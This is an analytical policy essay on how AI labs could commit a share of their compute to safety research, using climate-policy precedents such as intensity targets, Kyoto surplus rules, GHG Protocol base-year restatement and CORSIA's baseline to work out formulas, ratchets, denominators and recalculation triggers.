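Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It can promise to emit no more than 90 million tonnes, or to emit 10% less per dollar of GDP. Similarly, a lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents can promise its safety team 10,000 of them, or 10% of however many it has. Now suppose the economy and the lab both double in size. Without a pledge, the country would emit 200 million tonnes.

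| Pledge | Effort before growth | Effort after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Emit at most 90 million tonnes | Avoid 10 of 100 million tonnes (10%) | Avoid 110 of 200 million tonnes (55%) |
| Emit 10% less per dollar of GDP | Avoid 10 of 100 million tonnes (10%) | Avoid 20 of 200 million tonnes (10%) |
| Give safety 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10% of compute | 5% of compute |
| Give safety 10% of compute | 10% of compute | 10% of compute |

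A shrinking total has the opposite effect. In a deep recession, a country may meet a fixed emissions cap without trying, and negotiators call the unearned surplus "hot air". If the lab lost half its compute, the fixed 10,000 would be 20% of what remained.

Anyone who wants a strict promise from a growing lab should prefer a share to a fixed amount, although a strict climate negotiator will usually prefer a fixed cap. The standard complaint about intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of GDP, is that a country can meet one while its total emissions rise. With a share commitment, a rising total is the intended result, because the promise is meant to increase safety compute as the lab grows.

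The weakness of a share, in both settings, is that it ties safety effort to a lab's size rather than to the level of risk. If the risks from AI grow faster than the lab's compute, a constant share will not keep up with them.

### The record of intensity targets

In February 2002, President George W. Bush set a voluntary target for the United States to cut greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of GDP by 18% in ten years. C2ES, an American climate policy think tank, calculated that total emissions could still rise by 12%. Both figures are consistent with the economy growing by about 37%, because 0.82 × 1.37 is about 1.12.

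The target was also close to what would have happened anyway. C2ES pointed out that intensity had fallen by 16% during the 1990s, while total emissions rose by 14.1%. According to GAO's *Climate Change* (2003), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, the administration already expected a 14% fall in intensity and gave no specific basis for choosing 18%. Meeting the target would therefore have made emissions in 2012 only about 5% lower than expected (0.82 ÷ 0.86 = 0.95). A Dutch review, *An evaluation of the level of ambition and implications*, called it "modest at best". Although the target allowed emissions to rise, the 2008 recession and a switch from coal to gas brought US emissions in 2012 below their 2002 level.

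Labs could set shares that are just as easy to meet. A lab that already gives safety 6% of its research compute would give up nothing by promising 5%. Anyone judging a share commitment should first ask what the lab would have done without it.

China used intensity targets for longer. Its pledge under the 2009 Copenhagen Accord was to cut carbon dioxide per unit of GDP by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. A country whose economy triples over such a period can meet that pledge while its emissions rise by 65–80%. In September 2025 China announced its first absolute reduction target, to bring net greenhouse gas emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035. An absolute ceiling is much easier to accept once growth has slowed and emissions are near their peak. The choice between a fixed amount and a share also matters less for a lab whose total resources are barely changing, because the two stay close together.

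### Argentina's square root

Argentina proposed something between a fixed cap and an intensity target in 1999. Its emissions for 2008–2012 were not to exceed

$$E = 151.5 \times \sqrt{P}$$

where $P$ is average GDP over the five years, in millions of 1993 pesos, and $E$ is in thousands of tonnes of carbon equivalent. If GDP quadrupled, allowed emissions would double.

Argentina explained its choice in the document that announced the target. Forecasts of annual growth ran from 2.2% to 5.2%, and forecasts of emissions from 95 to 122 million tonnes, so a fixed cap might have been either too hard to meet or too loose to matter. A plain intensity target was also a poor fit, because livestock produced roughly 35% of the country's emissions and herd size depended more on world prices than on Argentina's own economy. Barros and Conte Grand (2002), in *Implications of a dynamic target of greenhouse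 gases emission reduction*, concluded that plain intensity targets are unsuitable for most developing countries for similar reasons. A target based on the square root of GDP matched past and projected emissions better.

The target never took effect because a new government, which opposed any emissions target, withdrew it. Conte Grand (2016), in *GDP-related emission targets weaknesses*, calculated that compliance would have required emissions 18% lower than they actually were. The planners had expected the formula to require a 10% cut from projected emissions, but GDP came in slightly below the forecast and emissions well above it. Part of the 18% gap may exist only because the target was not binding and the country did less to meet it.

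Conte Grand also found a problem with the GDP data. Political interference at the national statistics office distorted the official figures from 2007. A corrected series puts average GDP at 393 billion pesos instead of 424 billion, which would have required emissions to be 21% lower. Just as a country with a GDP-linked ceiling can emit more by overstating its GDP, a lab that commits a share of its compute to safety could give less by understating its total.

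Taking the square root roughly halves the effect of an error in the reported figure. Official GDP was 7.9% too high, but allowed emissions were only 3.9% too high. Similarly, a lab that hid a fifth of its compute would lower a share-based floor by 20% and a square-root floor by about 11%.

### A general formula

All these designs are cases of one formula. For a safety commitment it is

$$\text{floor} = k \times C^{a}$$

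where $C$ is the lab's total compute, $k$ is a constant that sets the starting level, and $a$ controls how the floor responds to growth. With $a = 0$ the floor is a fixed amount, and with $a = 1$ it is a share. With $a = 0.5$ it follows Argentina's rule, so the safety team's compute doubles when the lab's quadruples.

The table starts each version at 20% of 100,000 H100-equivalents and then triples the lab's compute twice.

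| $a$ | $k$ | Floor at 100,000 | Floor at 300,000 | Floor at 900,000 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 63.2 | 20,000 | 34,600 | 60,000 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 | 20% |

When compute triples every year, the safety share halves about every 15 months under the square-root rule, compared with seven and a half months for a fixed amount. A lab would need a reason to accept even the slower dilution. Argentina had one because it could show that part of its emissions didn't follow GDP. A lab might similarly argue that some safety work, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, doesn't grow in step with the number of chips. But the work of monitoring AI agents does grow with the number of agents, and nobody seems to have measured how the total safety workload scales. Until someone does, $a = 1$ is the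 safer default.

The exponent can also be above 1, which makes safety's share rise as the lab grows. With $a = 1.2$, the 20% in the table would become 31% after the two triplings. Such a rule needs an upper limit, because otherwise it would eventually assign all the lab's compute to safety.

A drafter should state the starting floor and the starting total, and say that the floor will grow with the square root of the total, rather than publish $k$ on its own. Most readers won't know what a figure like 63.2 means, and it changes if the lab counts its compute in different units.

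### Shares proposed for AI

Most proposals for AI labs use a share, and they differ in its size and in what else they restrict. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, contains the best-known one. VentureBeat reported that it asked companies and governments to put at least a third of AI research and development budgets towards "ensuring safety and ethical use". The press release for the final version, reproduced in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, describes the request as a third of budgets for assessing and mitigating risks.

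The proposal concerns money, but it can be roughly converted to compute. If research takes about 60% of a lab's compute, as Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025, a third of research compute is 20% of the total. Anthropic's measured 6% of research compute would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that the US government require labs to devote minimum shares of their compute to safety research and outside customers, for example 25% and 70%. Labs would have to publish the safety research, with limited exceptions. Together, these minimums would leave at most 5% of compute for capability research and everything else. The customer minimum matters because a lab under the 25% minimum alone could take all the extra safety compute from its customers and keep developing more capable models at full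 speed. The government would adjust both minimums as it measured how fast AI capabilities were growing.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ptd (2026) tied the share to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Labs would have to devote 25% of their compute to safety once models reached 205 points, and more as scores rose further. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where ptd puts safety at 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The analogy is loose because nuclear engineers know fairly well which safety systems a reactor needs.

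A trigger lets a lab agree today to something it would refuse to do today, but ptd's trigger, a score of 205, comes late. ptd uses a hack as a benchmark for AI-caused damage, and the strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scores 169. For simplicity, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, which would make a model at 205 almost 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. The trigger is also only 5 points below the level at which one forecast expects AI to outperform top human experts. ptd concedes that the demand is too small but argues that labs might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

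A sudden trigger would also force a lab at 5% to move a fifth of its compute overnight, which would give it an incentive to delay the test that produces the score. A sliding scale avoids the jump. If the share rose in a straight line from 5% at 169 points to 25% at 205, each extra point would add a little over half a percentage point. Someone outside the lab would still need to measure its unreleased models, since otherwise the lab could keep its score low by not releasing them.

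Dean and Larsen proposed the opposite kind of rule, a ceiling on capability research. In one illustration, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of compute. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, and other research, which includes safety, rises only from 4% to 11%. A ceiling like this slows capability research but doesn't ensure that safety gets much of the freed compute.

Capping capability research as a percentage of compute has the main weakness of intensity targets, because the activity that causes the danger can still grow as total compute grows. Suppose a lab cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 15%, the cap that Dean and Larsen use to estimate the resulting slowdown. If its total compute triples every year, capability research will use as much compute as it did before the cut in about 16 months. A fixed ceiling in H100-equivalents would not loosen as the lab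 grew. A lab that promises both a minimum for safety and a maximum for capability research may therefore want to set the minimum as a percentage and the maximum as a fixed amount.

### Adding a ratchet

A share commitment protects a safety team while the lab grows, but it lets the team's compute fall when the lab's total falls. A ratchet closes that gap. In each period the floor is whichever is larger, the current share or the previous floor:

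$$\text{floor}_t = \max(s \times C_t,\ \text{floor}_{t-1})$$

Suppose a lab promises safety 20% of its compute and has 100,000, 300,000, 200,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents in four successive years, with the drop in the third year because some short-term leases run out. A plain share gives safety 20,000, 60,000, 40,000 and 80,000. A rising floor keeps the third figure at 60,000, which is 30% of the lab's compute that year.

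The ratchet also gives some protection if a lab changes the denominator. If a lab with 300,000 H100-equivalents tried to halve its floor of 60,000 by counting only research compute, the ratchet would keep the floor at 60,000 until research compute had doubled. At a lab whose compute triples every year, that would take less than eight months, so the ratchet gives outsiders some time to object but little protection after that.

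The ratchet should lock in the promised floor rather than the amount the safety team received, or the lab will hesitate to lend the team extra chips for a busy month. The floor also needs a cap, such as 40% of current compute, because a lab that lost most of its capacity might otherwise owe the team more chips than it had.

### Who gives up the compute

Every extra chip for safety comes from some other use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking that chip from customers with taking it from capability research.

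The lab in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from when AI automates coding to when it outperforms top experts. Gan assumes, following an AI Futures Project example, that humans have a 75% chance of losing control of AI in that period if the lab changes nothing. The risk figures below all depend on that assumption, so the differences between policies are more informative than the figures themselves.

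Capability research advances with the square root of the compute it gets. Halving its share slows it to about 71% of its normal pace and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Safety research builds up knowledge at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

where $s$ is safety's share. The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Knowledge then reduces all later danger in proportion, so the amount that halves the risk per month today also halves it next year.

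If the lab takes compute for safety from customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule and customers get less service in the meantime. If it takes the compute from capability research, each new level of capability arrives later, and safety researchers have learned more by then. But the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's baseline, a unit of compute taken from capability research still cuts risk by 25% more than one taken from customers.

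Taking compute from capability research can reduce service to customers more than taking it from customers directly. Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose, and the result depends on how many research chips can switch to serving customers once the takeoff period ends. If they all can, every month of delay postpones a large improvement in service, so taking compute from customers reduces risk with less lost service. If none can, delay postpones a smaller improvement, and capability research is the better source. The two options are equal when customers can use 63.5% of the lab's compute after the period ends.

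This break-even point ranges from 36.5% to about 240%, depending on how quickly Gan assumes extra compute loses value to customers. Above 100%, the lab always loses less by taking compute from capability research. The break-even point also rises with the share of compute the lab devotes to research. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan recommends slowing capability research, which is the better choice in every case in the model once research reaches 64% of compute. The 73% would pass that threshold if it were all research, but it includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

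A lab that promises only a share can choose where the resources come from. If the promise is partly meant to slow capability research, it must include a customer minimum like that of Lifland and colleagues or a limit on capability research.

### Committing before the science is clear

A lab might object that it can't sensibly promise a share for several years without knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan tests this by having a regulator fix constant shares before knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. The descriptions differ in how productive the research is, whether its findings still apply to stronger models, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period, among other things. Gan then compares the result with the constant shares a regulator who knew the true description would have picked.

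In the ten cases where safety work does not also advance capabilities, committing early adds at most 0.28 percentage points of catastrophe risk. The increase is small because the regulator knows in advance how much each allocation will cost customers and delay progress, and the ranking of the acceptable allocations barely changes from case to case. In the other three cases, where safety work also speeds up capability research, committing early adds up to 5.9 points in the main comparison. A given safety share causes less delay and costs customers less in these cases, so a regulator who knew this could have set a larger share.

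This suggests committing to a share now and revisiting the percentage if mixed-purpose work turns out to be common. Under Gan's assumptions, that revision would raise it. Uncertainty about whether safety research works well is a much weaker reason to wait.

The test compares only constant shares, though, and a share that falls over time does better in the model. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%, and customers lose 11.5% of their service over the 18 months. For the same loss of service, a schedule that starts with over a third of compute in safety and falls to 5% lowers the chance to 51%. The falling schedule does better because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less when models are still relatively weak.

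This is the opposite of ptd's rising share. But by the time the schedule reaches 5%, about 15 months in, the lab's compute has grown almost sixfold, so safety has only slightly fewer chips than it had on the first day. The model's best schedule therefore ends up close to a large fixed number of chips granted early.

It would be a mistake to draft a falling share based on this result. Gan's model assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips, and that knowledge never goes out of date. The schedule could start to favor a rising share only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period, which is quite possible if most useful experiments need models that don't exist yet. The model also assumes that the lab follows the schedule exactly. A real lab that promised 35% now and 5% later might be late in providing the 35% but still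 cut to 5% on time.

Starting early still matters. A lab that promises 25% beginning in two years gives up work that would have made the models it builds in the meantime safer, so a drafter should be willing to accept a smaller share that applies immediately.

### Spending and results

The most serious objection to any of these formulas is that they reward labs for how many resources they use. A lab could give safety 25% of its compute and waste most of it. A team that found a way to monitor agents with half the chips would have to find another use for the rest to meet the commitment. In Gan's baseline, raising safety's share from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by only 62%, even assuming competent researchers who are trying to succeed.

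The comparison with climate policy makes the objection stronger. Even a weak intensity target is based on tonnes of emissions, which cause the harm. A promise about safety compute is more like a promise to spend 1% of GDP on clean energy, which might reduce emissions a lot or hardly at all.

Lifland and colleagues accept the point about their own proposal, calling compute rules "imperfect proxies" for lowering risk. In the long term, they would prefer to limit risk itself, for example to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside experts assessing each company. This would reward risk reductions that a 25% compute rule ignores, such as a lab's switch to safer algorithms that need ten times the compute.

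But they also say that such a system needs more preparation, and that its subjective judgments leave it more exposed to government incompetence or malice. Outsiders can count GPU-hours today, but nobody can reliably measure how much a month of safety research reduced the risk of catastrophe, which is the quantity that matters in Gan's model. Researchers also need compute before they can produce results, and a lab that waited for results before allocating chips would be returning to the kind of quarterly requests that failed OpenAI's Superalignment team.

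A compute share is therefore worth having as a guarantee of capacity, as long as nobody treats it as evidence that the lab is safe. The lab can report separately on what it wants the compute to achieve, such as the proportion of agent activity its monitors cover. It should not be able to reduce the share by declaring those goals met, at least until someone independent can judge whether they have been.

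A simpler remedy for the pressure to waste compute is to let the safety team save part of its allotment for later. The lab should count the savings in percentage points rather than GPU-hours, because a fixed number of GPU-hours quickly becomes a smaller share of a growing lab's compute. A team promised 20% of the lab's compute that needs only 15% this quarter could then use 25% next quarter.

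## Setting the baseline and the denominator, and when to recalculate them

A promise to give safety 20% is incomplete until the lab says what total the 20% refers to, when it measures that total, and which later events require it to measure again. Climate negotiators and accountants have faced all three problems and sometimes handled them badly.

### Surplus allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries, used 1990 as its base year. Accounting rules published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, let formerly communist countries choose another historical year or period. A country's allowance was its base-year emissions multiplied by the percentage it had promised and by the number of years in the commitment period. A country that emitted less than its allowance could sell the unused units, each worth one tonne,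 or keep them for the next period.

By 1997, emissions in Russia, Ukraine and most of central and eastern Europe had dropped far below their 1990 level, so these countries received allowances they did not need. Kollmuss (2013), in *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*, put the total surplus from the first period, 2008–2012, at over 13 billion tonnes, of which Russia held 5.8 billion and Ukraine 2.6 billion. If countries had used all of it, those with targets for the next period could have met them without any further cuts until well after 2020.

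For 2013–2020, Ukraine promised to emit 24% less than in 1990. This target allowed 706 million tonnes a year, well above both the 390 million Ukraine had averaged in 2008–2010 and the 442 million in one projection for the new period.

At a conference in Doha in 2012, governments agreed on a rule to stop this. It cancelled any part of a country's new allowance that exceeded its average annual emissions in 2008–2010, multiplied by the eight years of the period. Ukraine's allowance would fall to 390 million tonnes a year, 12% below the projection. Across all the countries with targets, the rule would cancel 3.6 billion units and turn an expected surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion.

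The rule was hard to game because 2008–2010 was already over, so no country could raise its emissions to earn a bigger allowance. But it came late, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to withdraw. UNFCCC's *Request from Kazakhstan for clarification* (2013) records a dispute about which data the calculation should use. The amendment containing the rule had still not entered into force in December 2019, a year before the period ended. Governments also let countries keep the old surplus, but a country could buy old units only from others with a target for 2013–2020, and only up to 2% of its own first-period allowance. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty Targets* (2019) counted 14.1 billion leftover units and warned that the Doha amendment did not settle what would happen to them after 2020.

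### Base years in company pledges

Companies usually choose their own base year, which gives them more freedom than countries had. A company that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2015 and 70,000 in 2025 could promise in 2026 to cut emissions to 30% below their 2015 level, a target it has already met.

The GHG Protocol, the main accounting rules for company emissions, does little to prevent this. Its *Corporate Standard* (2004), produced with the business association WBCSD, requires companies to choose a base year with verifiable data and give a reason for the choice. It also lets them use an average of several years. A working group is now revising the standard, and its subgroup on base years has proposed requiring a year that represents typical conditions, according to the slides for *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #5* (2026).

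The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity that sets standards for company climate targets, is stricter. Its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 Criteria* (2026), which takes effect in February 2027, requires a company to use the most recent year with comprehensive data. If that year doesn't reflect the company's structure and activities, the company can pick another but must publish a justification. The company in the example would have to start from 70,000 tonnes, so a 30% cut would take it to 49,000. It could still advertise this as a 51% cut since 2015 if the body that validates its target had confirmed that the two cuts are equivalent.

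### The baseline for a lab

A lab that commits to a minimum level of safety resources benefits from a low baseline, unlike a company with an emissions limit, which benefits from a high one. Labs grow so fast that choosing an early baseline date is enough to make the baseline low. By Epoch AI's estimates, 20% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2024 was only 3.5% of what it had a year later.

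Averaging has the same effect. A multi-year average smooths out unusual years for a company with stable emissions. But if a lab's compute has tripled every year, its average over the past three years is only 29% of the current level, so a promise of 20% of that average amounts to less than 6% of today's compute.

A lab can also define its commitment relative to what safety received in the past. Suppose safety got 2% of a lab's compute last year and the lab promises to double that amount. If the lab's total compute has tripled since, the doubled amount is about 1.3% of the total, so safety's share has fallen. The promise also requires less compute if the lab gave safety little in the baseline year.

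SBTi's preference for recent data therefore suits labs, but a full year is too long a baseline period. At a lab whose compute triples every year, a three-month-old figure is 24% below current compute. The baseline should be the compute in service on the day the promise takes effect.

The Doha rule also suggests setting the first floor no lower than the share safety received in a recent period. That period should have ended before the lab started drafting the commitment, so that the lab can't lower the floor by cutting the safety team's compute beforehand.

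A lab also should not earn credit toward later quarters for exceeding an easy floor. If its floor is 5% and it gives safety 8% for four quarters, it would build up 12 percentage points of credit, enough to give safety nothing for the next two quarters. This differs from letting a safety team save compute for its own later use, because the credit would let the lab use safety's share for other work.

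### Which compute goes in the denominator

Dean and Larsen's made-up disclosure shows how much the choice of denominator matters. It gives 64% of compute to capability research, 4% to other research, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 19% to customers, with 7% idle. The remaining 2% is customer traffic that feeds back into training, which Dean and Larsen add to capability research to make 66%. If all the "other research" is safety research, safety's share could be any of these:

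| Counted as safety | Denominator | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other research (4) | All compute in use (93) | 4.3% |
| Other research (4) | Research compute (68) | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | Research compute and classifiers (72) | 11.1% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | Research compute (68) | 11.8% |

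The lab could truthfully report 4% or nearly 12% without reallocating any chips. The last row is the least defensible because it counts classifiers as safety but leaves them out of the total. Companies that report emissions per unit of output can make the same mistake. In August 2026, 25 of 35 working group members fully supported requiring both parts of such a ratio to cover the same operations, and six more supported it with minor edits, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026).

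The denominator also affects comparisons between labs. Anthropic's measured 6% of research compute would be about 3.6% of its total compute if research still takes the 60% share that Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

A good argument for using research compute as the denominator is that it compares safety research with the capability research it has to keep up with, and a lab doesn't have to give safety research more chips just because it has more customers. But the lab can shrink this denominator. In Dean and Larsen's other illustration, where capability research falls to 19% of compute and other research rises to 11%, total research drops from 68% to 30%. A promise of 20% of research compute would then require 6% of all compute instead of 13.6%. A lab might make this shift to slow down, but it might also make it for a few months because customers were paying well.

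"Research compute" is also hard to define. Dean and Larsen classify evaluations, internal coding agents, and models' practice attempts during reinforcement learning as internal inference. A lab that defined "research compute" as training jobs could leave out all three.

Total compute is the better denominator for a promise, with the research share published beside it. Outsiders can check a total against chip purchases and electrical capacity without sorting jobs into categories. Safety's allotment then grows with the customer business, but so does some of the safety work, such as watching for misuse. A lab that finds 20% of total compute too expensive should promise a smaller percentage of the total, which readers will understand, rather than 20% of some part of it.

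### Rented, partner and idle compute

"All compute" needs a definition too. A lab that owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and rents 200,000 more could promise 20% of "our chips", counting only those it owns, and deliver 6.7% of the compute it uses. A promise should cover all the compute a company uses, as Dean and Larsen's log does.

Partner compute is harder to count because a cloud company may sell access to a lab's models from its own chips, or train a model jointly with the lab. Dean and Larsen list external compute among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because a lab can end up using it without meaning to deceive anyone. They recommend that labs state in each report that they are not doing such work elsewhere. A promise could count every chip that runs research for the lab, whoever owns it, and list separately the chips that partners use to serve their own customers.

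A lab inside a larger company raises a similar problem. SBTi's default boundary is the whole corporate group, and a subsidiary that wants its own boundary has to justify it. For Google DeepMind, the group boundary would include chips that run Google's search engine and its cloud customers' software. But a boundary around DeepMind alone would let Google lower the total by moving a research team to another division. A workable compromise is to count all chips in the group that develop or run the AI models named in the promise.

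In Dean and Larsen's example, leaving out idle chips would reduce a 20% promise only slightly, to 18.6% of all compute. The reduction is larger just after a big delivery. If 30% of a lab's chips are in racks it hasn't started using, the promise falls to 14%. The lab should therefore count idle chips and add new racks to the total a fixed time after delivery, say 30 days, even if they are still unused.

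### How the GHG Protocol restates a base year

The 2004 edition of the *Corporate Standard* is still the latest, according to GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026). GHG Protocol (2026) plans to consult in the second quarter of 2027 on a replacement written jointly with the standards body ISO, and to publish it in late 2028.

Under the current rules, a company first writes a recalculation policy, including any threshold for deciding whether a change is significant. It must then restate its base year after a significant merger, acquisition or sale. WBCSD illustrates this with three imaginary companies, whose emissions here are in tonnes of carbon dioxide:

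| Event | Original base year | Emissions now | Restated base year | Change before restatement | Change after restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma buys a facility that emitted 15 tonnes in the base year | 50 | 80 | 65 | +60% | +23% |
| Beta sells a unit that emitted 25 tonnes in the base year | 75 | 60 | 50 | −20% | +20% |
| Teta buys a facility built after the base year | 50 | 80 | 50 | +60% | +60% |

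Without restating its baseline, Beta could report a 20% cut in emissions even though emissions from the operations it kept had risen by 20%. Teta does not adjust its baseline because the facility it bought had no emissions in the base year.

Outsourcing can have the same effect as a sale. If a manufacturer stops running its own trucks and hires a trucking company, its reported emissions fall even though the trucking emissions still occur. The manufacturer then has to restate its base year, unless it also reports its contractors' emissions and so still counts the trucking.

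A company should also restate its base year if a change of method or an error has a significant effect. If it gets better data on its electricity supplier, it applies the new data to the base year too. But if it switches to a cleaner fuel, it leaves the base year unchanged, because its emissions really have changed. The company must apply its policy consistently, whether restatement would make its record look better or worse.

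Organic growth and decline never lead to restatement, even when a company changes its product mix or closes a plant.

### The 5% threshold and periodic review

The 2004 standard lets companies set their own significance threshold. In the August poll, 24 of 35 members supported a recommended maximum of 5% of emissions. One member objected that an error below the threshold could still decide whether a company had met its target. The working group has also not decided whether an acquisition and a sale in the same year should cancel out, or exactly when many small changes add up to a significant one.

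SBTi already has firmer rules. A company must restate its base year when changes together alter total emissions in any of three "scopes" by 5% or more. The scopes are the company's own sources, its purchased energy, and the rest of its value chain. The company checks for mergers and similar events throughout the target period, and for method changes and errors at the end of that period. A large company must obtain at least limited assurance on the restated figures. If the old target no longer meets the standard, the company must revise it.

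SBTi targets now run for five years and end with an assessment. This cycle replaces the earlier mandatory five-year review, according to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Each new target gets a new base year, again the most recent one with comprehensive data.

Five years is far too long for a lab. A company that grows 5% a year is 28% larger after five years, but a lab whose compute triples every year grows that much in less than three months. The 5% threshold also needs adjusting. After two years of tripling, a purchase worth 5% of the lab's baseline compute is only about 0.6% of its current compute, so a lab should compare each change with its current total.

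### Why organic growth needs the opposite rule

An emissions limit is strict because a company can't restate its base year to account for organic growth. Suppose Gamma had promised to emit 20% less than the 50 tonnes it emitted in its base year, which limits it to 40 tonnes. If its production grows and emissions reach 60 tonnes, it has to cut 20. If it could restate the base year to 60, the limit would rise to 48 and it would have to cut only 12.

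The same exemption would defeat the purpose of a safety floor, because a lab that copied the GHG Protocol's rules would have to raise the floor after a merger but not after organic growth. Suppose a lab with 50,000 H100-equivalents promises safety 20% of its baseline compute, or 10,000. If it then buys and rents chips until it has 150,000, that counts as organic growth, so the baseline stays at 50,000 and safety's guaranteed share falls to 6.7%. If the lab had instead merged with one that already had 100,000 on the baseline date, the baseline would have risen to 150,000 and the floor to 30,000.

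The reasoning behind the exemption supports the opposite rule for labs. WBCSD explains that a merger only moves existing emissions between companies, whereas growth adds new emissions to the atmosphere and should count against the company. New compute is also a real change, since it lets a lab build more capable models. For growth to count against a lab that has promised a minimum, that minimum must rise as the lab grows.

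A share commitment does this automatically, while a fixed amount needs regular resets. For a lab whose compute triples every year, the table shows what happens to a 20% promise between resets:

| Time between resets | Safety's share just before a reset | Safety's share over the whole interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 6.7% | 11% |
| 3 months | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| 1 month | 18.3% | 19.1% |

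Quarterly resets keep most of the promise's value, and monthly ones keep nearly all of it. Climate accountants are moving away from regular resets. The GHG Protocol currently lets companies that grow through acquisitions use a "rolling" base year, which moves forward at regular intervals, but 41 of 47 members of a GHG Protocol working group supported abolishing that option in its present form. A fixed base year allows like-for-like comparison over a longer period, which is useful for a limit that has to tighten over decades, but outsiders should want a rolling baseline for a minimum at a growing lab.

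### CORSIA's baseline after the traffic collapse of 2020

CORSIA, a UN scheme for international aviation, shows how a baseline can change under pressure. Airlines have to offset the sector's emissions above a baseline by paying for reductions elsewhere. When the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, adopted the scheme in 2016, it set the baseline at the sector's average emissions for 2019 and 2020. In 2020, the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

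Suppose emissions were 100 units in 2019 and 40 in 2020. The baseline, as the average of the two years, would be 70, so if traffic recovered and emissions reached 90, airlines would have to offset 20 units even though they were still flying less than before the pandemic. With 2019 alone as the baseline, they would not have to offset anything until emissions passed 100. IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimated that dropping 2020 could save the industry $15 billion, S&P Global reported.

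AIN's *IATA, Green Lobby at Odds over New Baseline for Corsia* (2020) reports that ICAO's 36-member council agreed on 30 June 2020 to use 2019 alone as the baseline. ICAO (2020) said it made the change because of the "inappropriate economic burden" of the old baseline, and it limited the change to the pilot phase, 2021–2023.

The council had a reasonable case. Beveridge & Diamond's *CORSIA Updates* pointed out that the old formula would have treated much of the return to normal traffic as growth. If traffic had grown normally in 2020, the two-year average would have been slightly higher than the 2019 figure, so the new baseline was no looser than governments had expected in 2016. The council also relied on a safeguard clause in an existing resolution.

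Critics objected to who made the change and to its effect. *ICAO Council Bows to Aviation Industry Request*, a statement quoting the lawyer Annie Petsonk, noted that an assembly of more than 190 countries had set the original baseline, but the much smaller council changed it at IATA's request. In *CORSIA, EU takes a position in favour of 2019 as baseline period*, Genicot quoted a critic who predicted that emissions would stay below the new baseline until 2023 or even 2025, so airlines would not have to offset anything before then.

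ICAO was probably right to drop 2020, but it had left itself too much discretion. It had chosen a baseline that depended on a future year, and its test of "inappropriate economic burden" had no numerical threshold. A rule written in 2016 could have excluded any year in which traffic moved by more than, say, 20% in either direction. That rule would also have excluded an unusually busy year, which airlines would have had no reason to ask ICAO to remove.

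A lab could make a similar case after renting a lot of extra chips for one quarter, arguing that an exceptional quarter should not set a floor that can't fall. The ratchet described earlier already deals with this by capping the floor at 40% of current compute, so the drafter can rule out any other adjustment for unusual quarters in advance.

### Triggers for a lab

The list below applies to commitments that promise a share of all compute and include a ratchet. The thresholds are judgments, starting from the 5% threshold used in climate accounting.

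| Event | Threshold | What the lab does | Direction the floor may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic growth | None; the lab measures every quarter | Applies the percentage to the new total | Up |
| Merger or acquisition | 5% of current compute, adding up deals since the last count | Measures again at once instead of waiting for the quarter's end | Up |
| Sale or spin-off | 5% of current compute, and the lab no longer uses the chips | Lowers the floor in proportion to the compute that left | Down, in proportion |
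| Work moved to outside chips | 1% of current compute | Adds those chips to the total | Up |
| New definition, chip-conversion ratio or denominator | Any change | Converts the percentage so that safety keeps the same compute | None |
| Error in past figures | 5% in total, or any error that hid a missed floor | Corrects the record and makes up any shortfall | Up or down |
| Sharp loss of compute | Floor exceeds 40% of current compute | Lowers the floor to 40% until the total recovers | Down, temporarily |
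| Review of the percentage | Every 12 months | Keeps or raises the percentage | Up |

Acquisitions and sales should not cancel out. A lab that bought a data centre for serving customers and sold a research cluster of the same size would have the same total capacity but much less for research. The condition on sales also covers a lab that sells a data centre and rents it back. The floor does not change in that case, because the lab still uses the chips.

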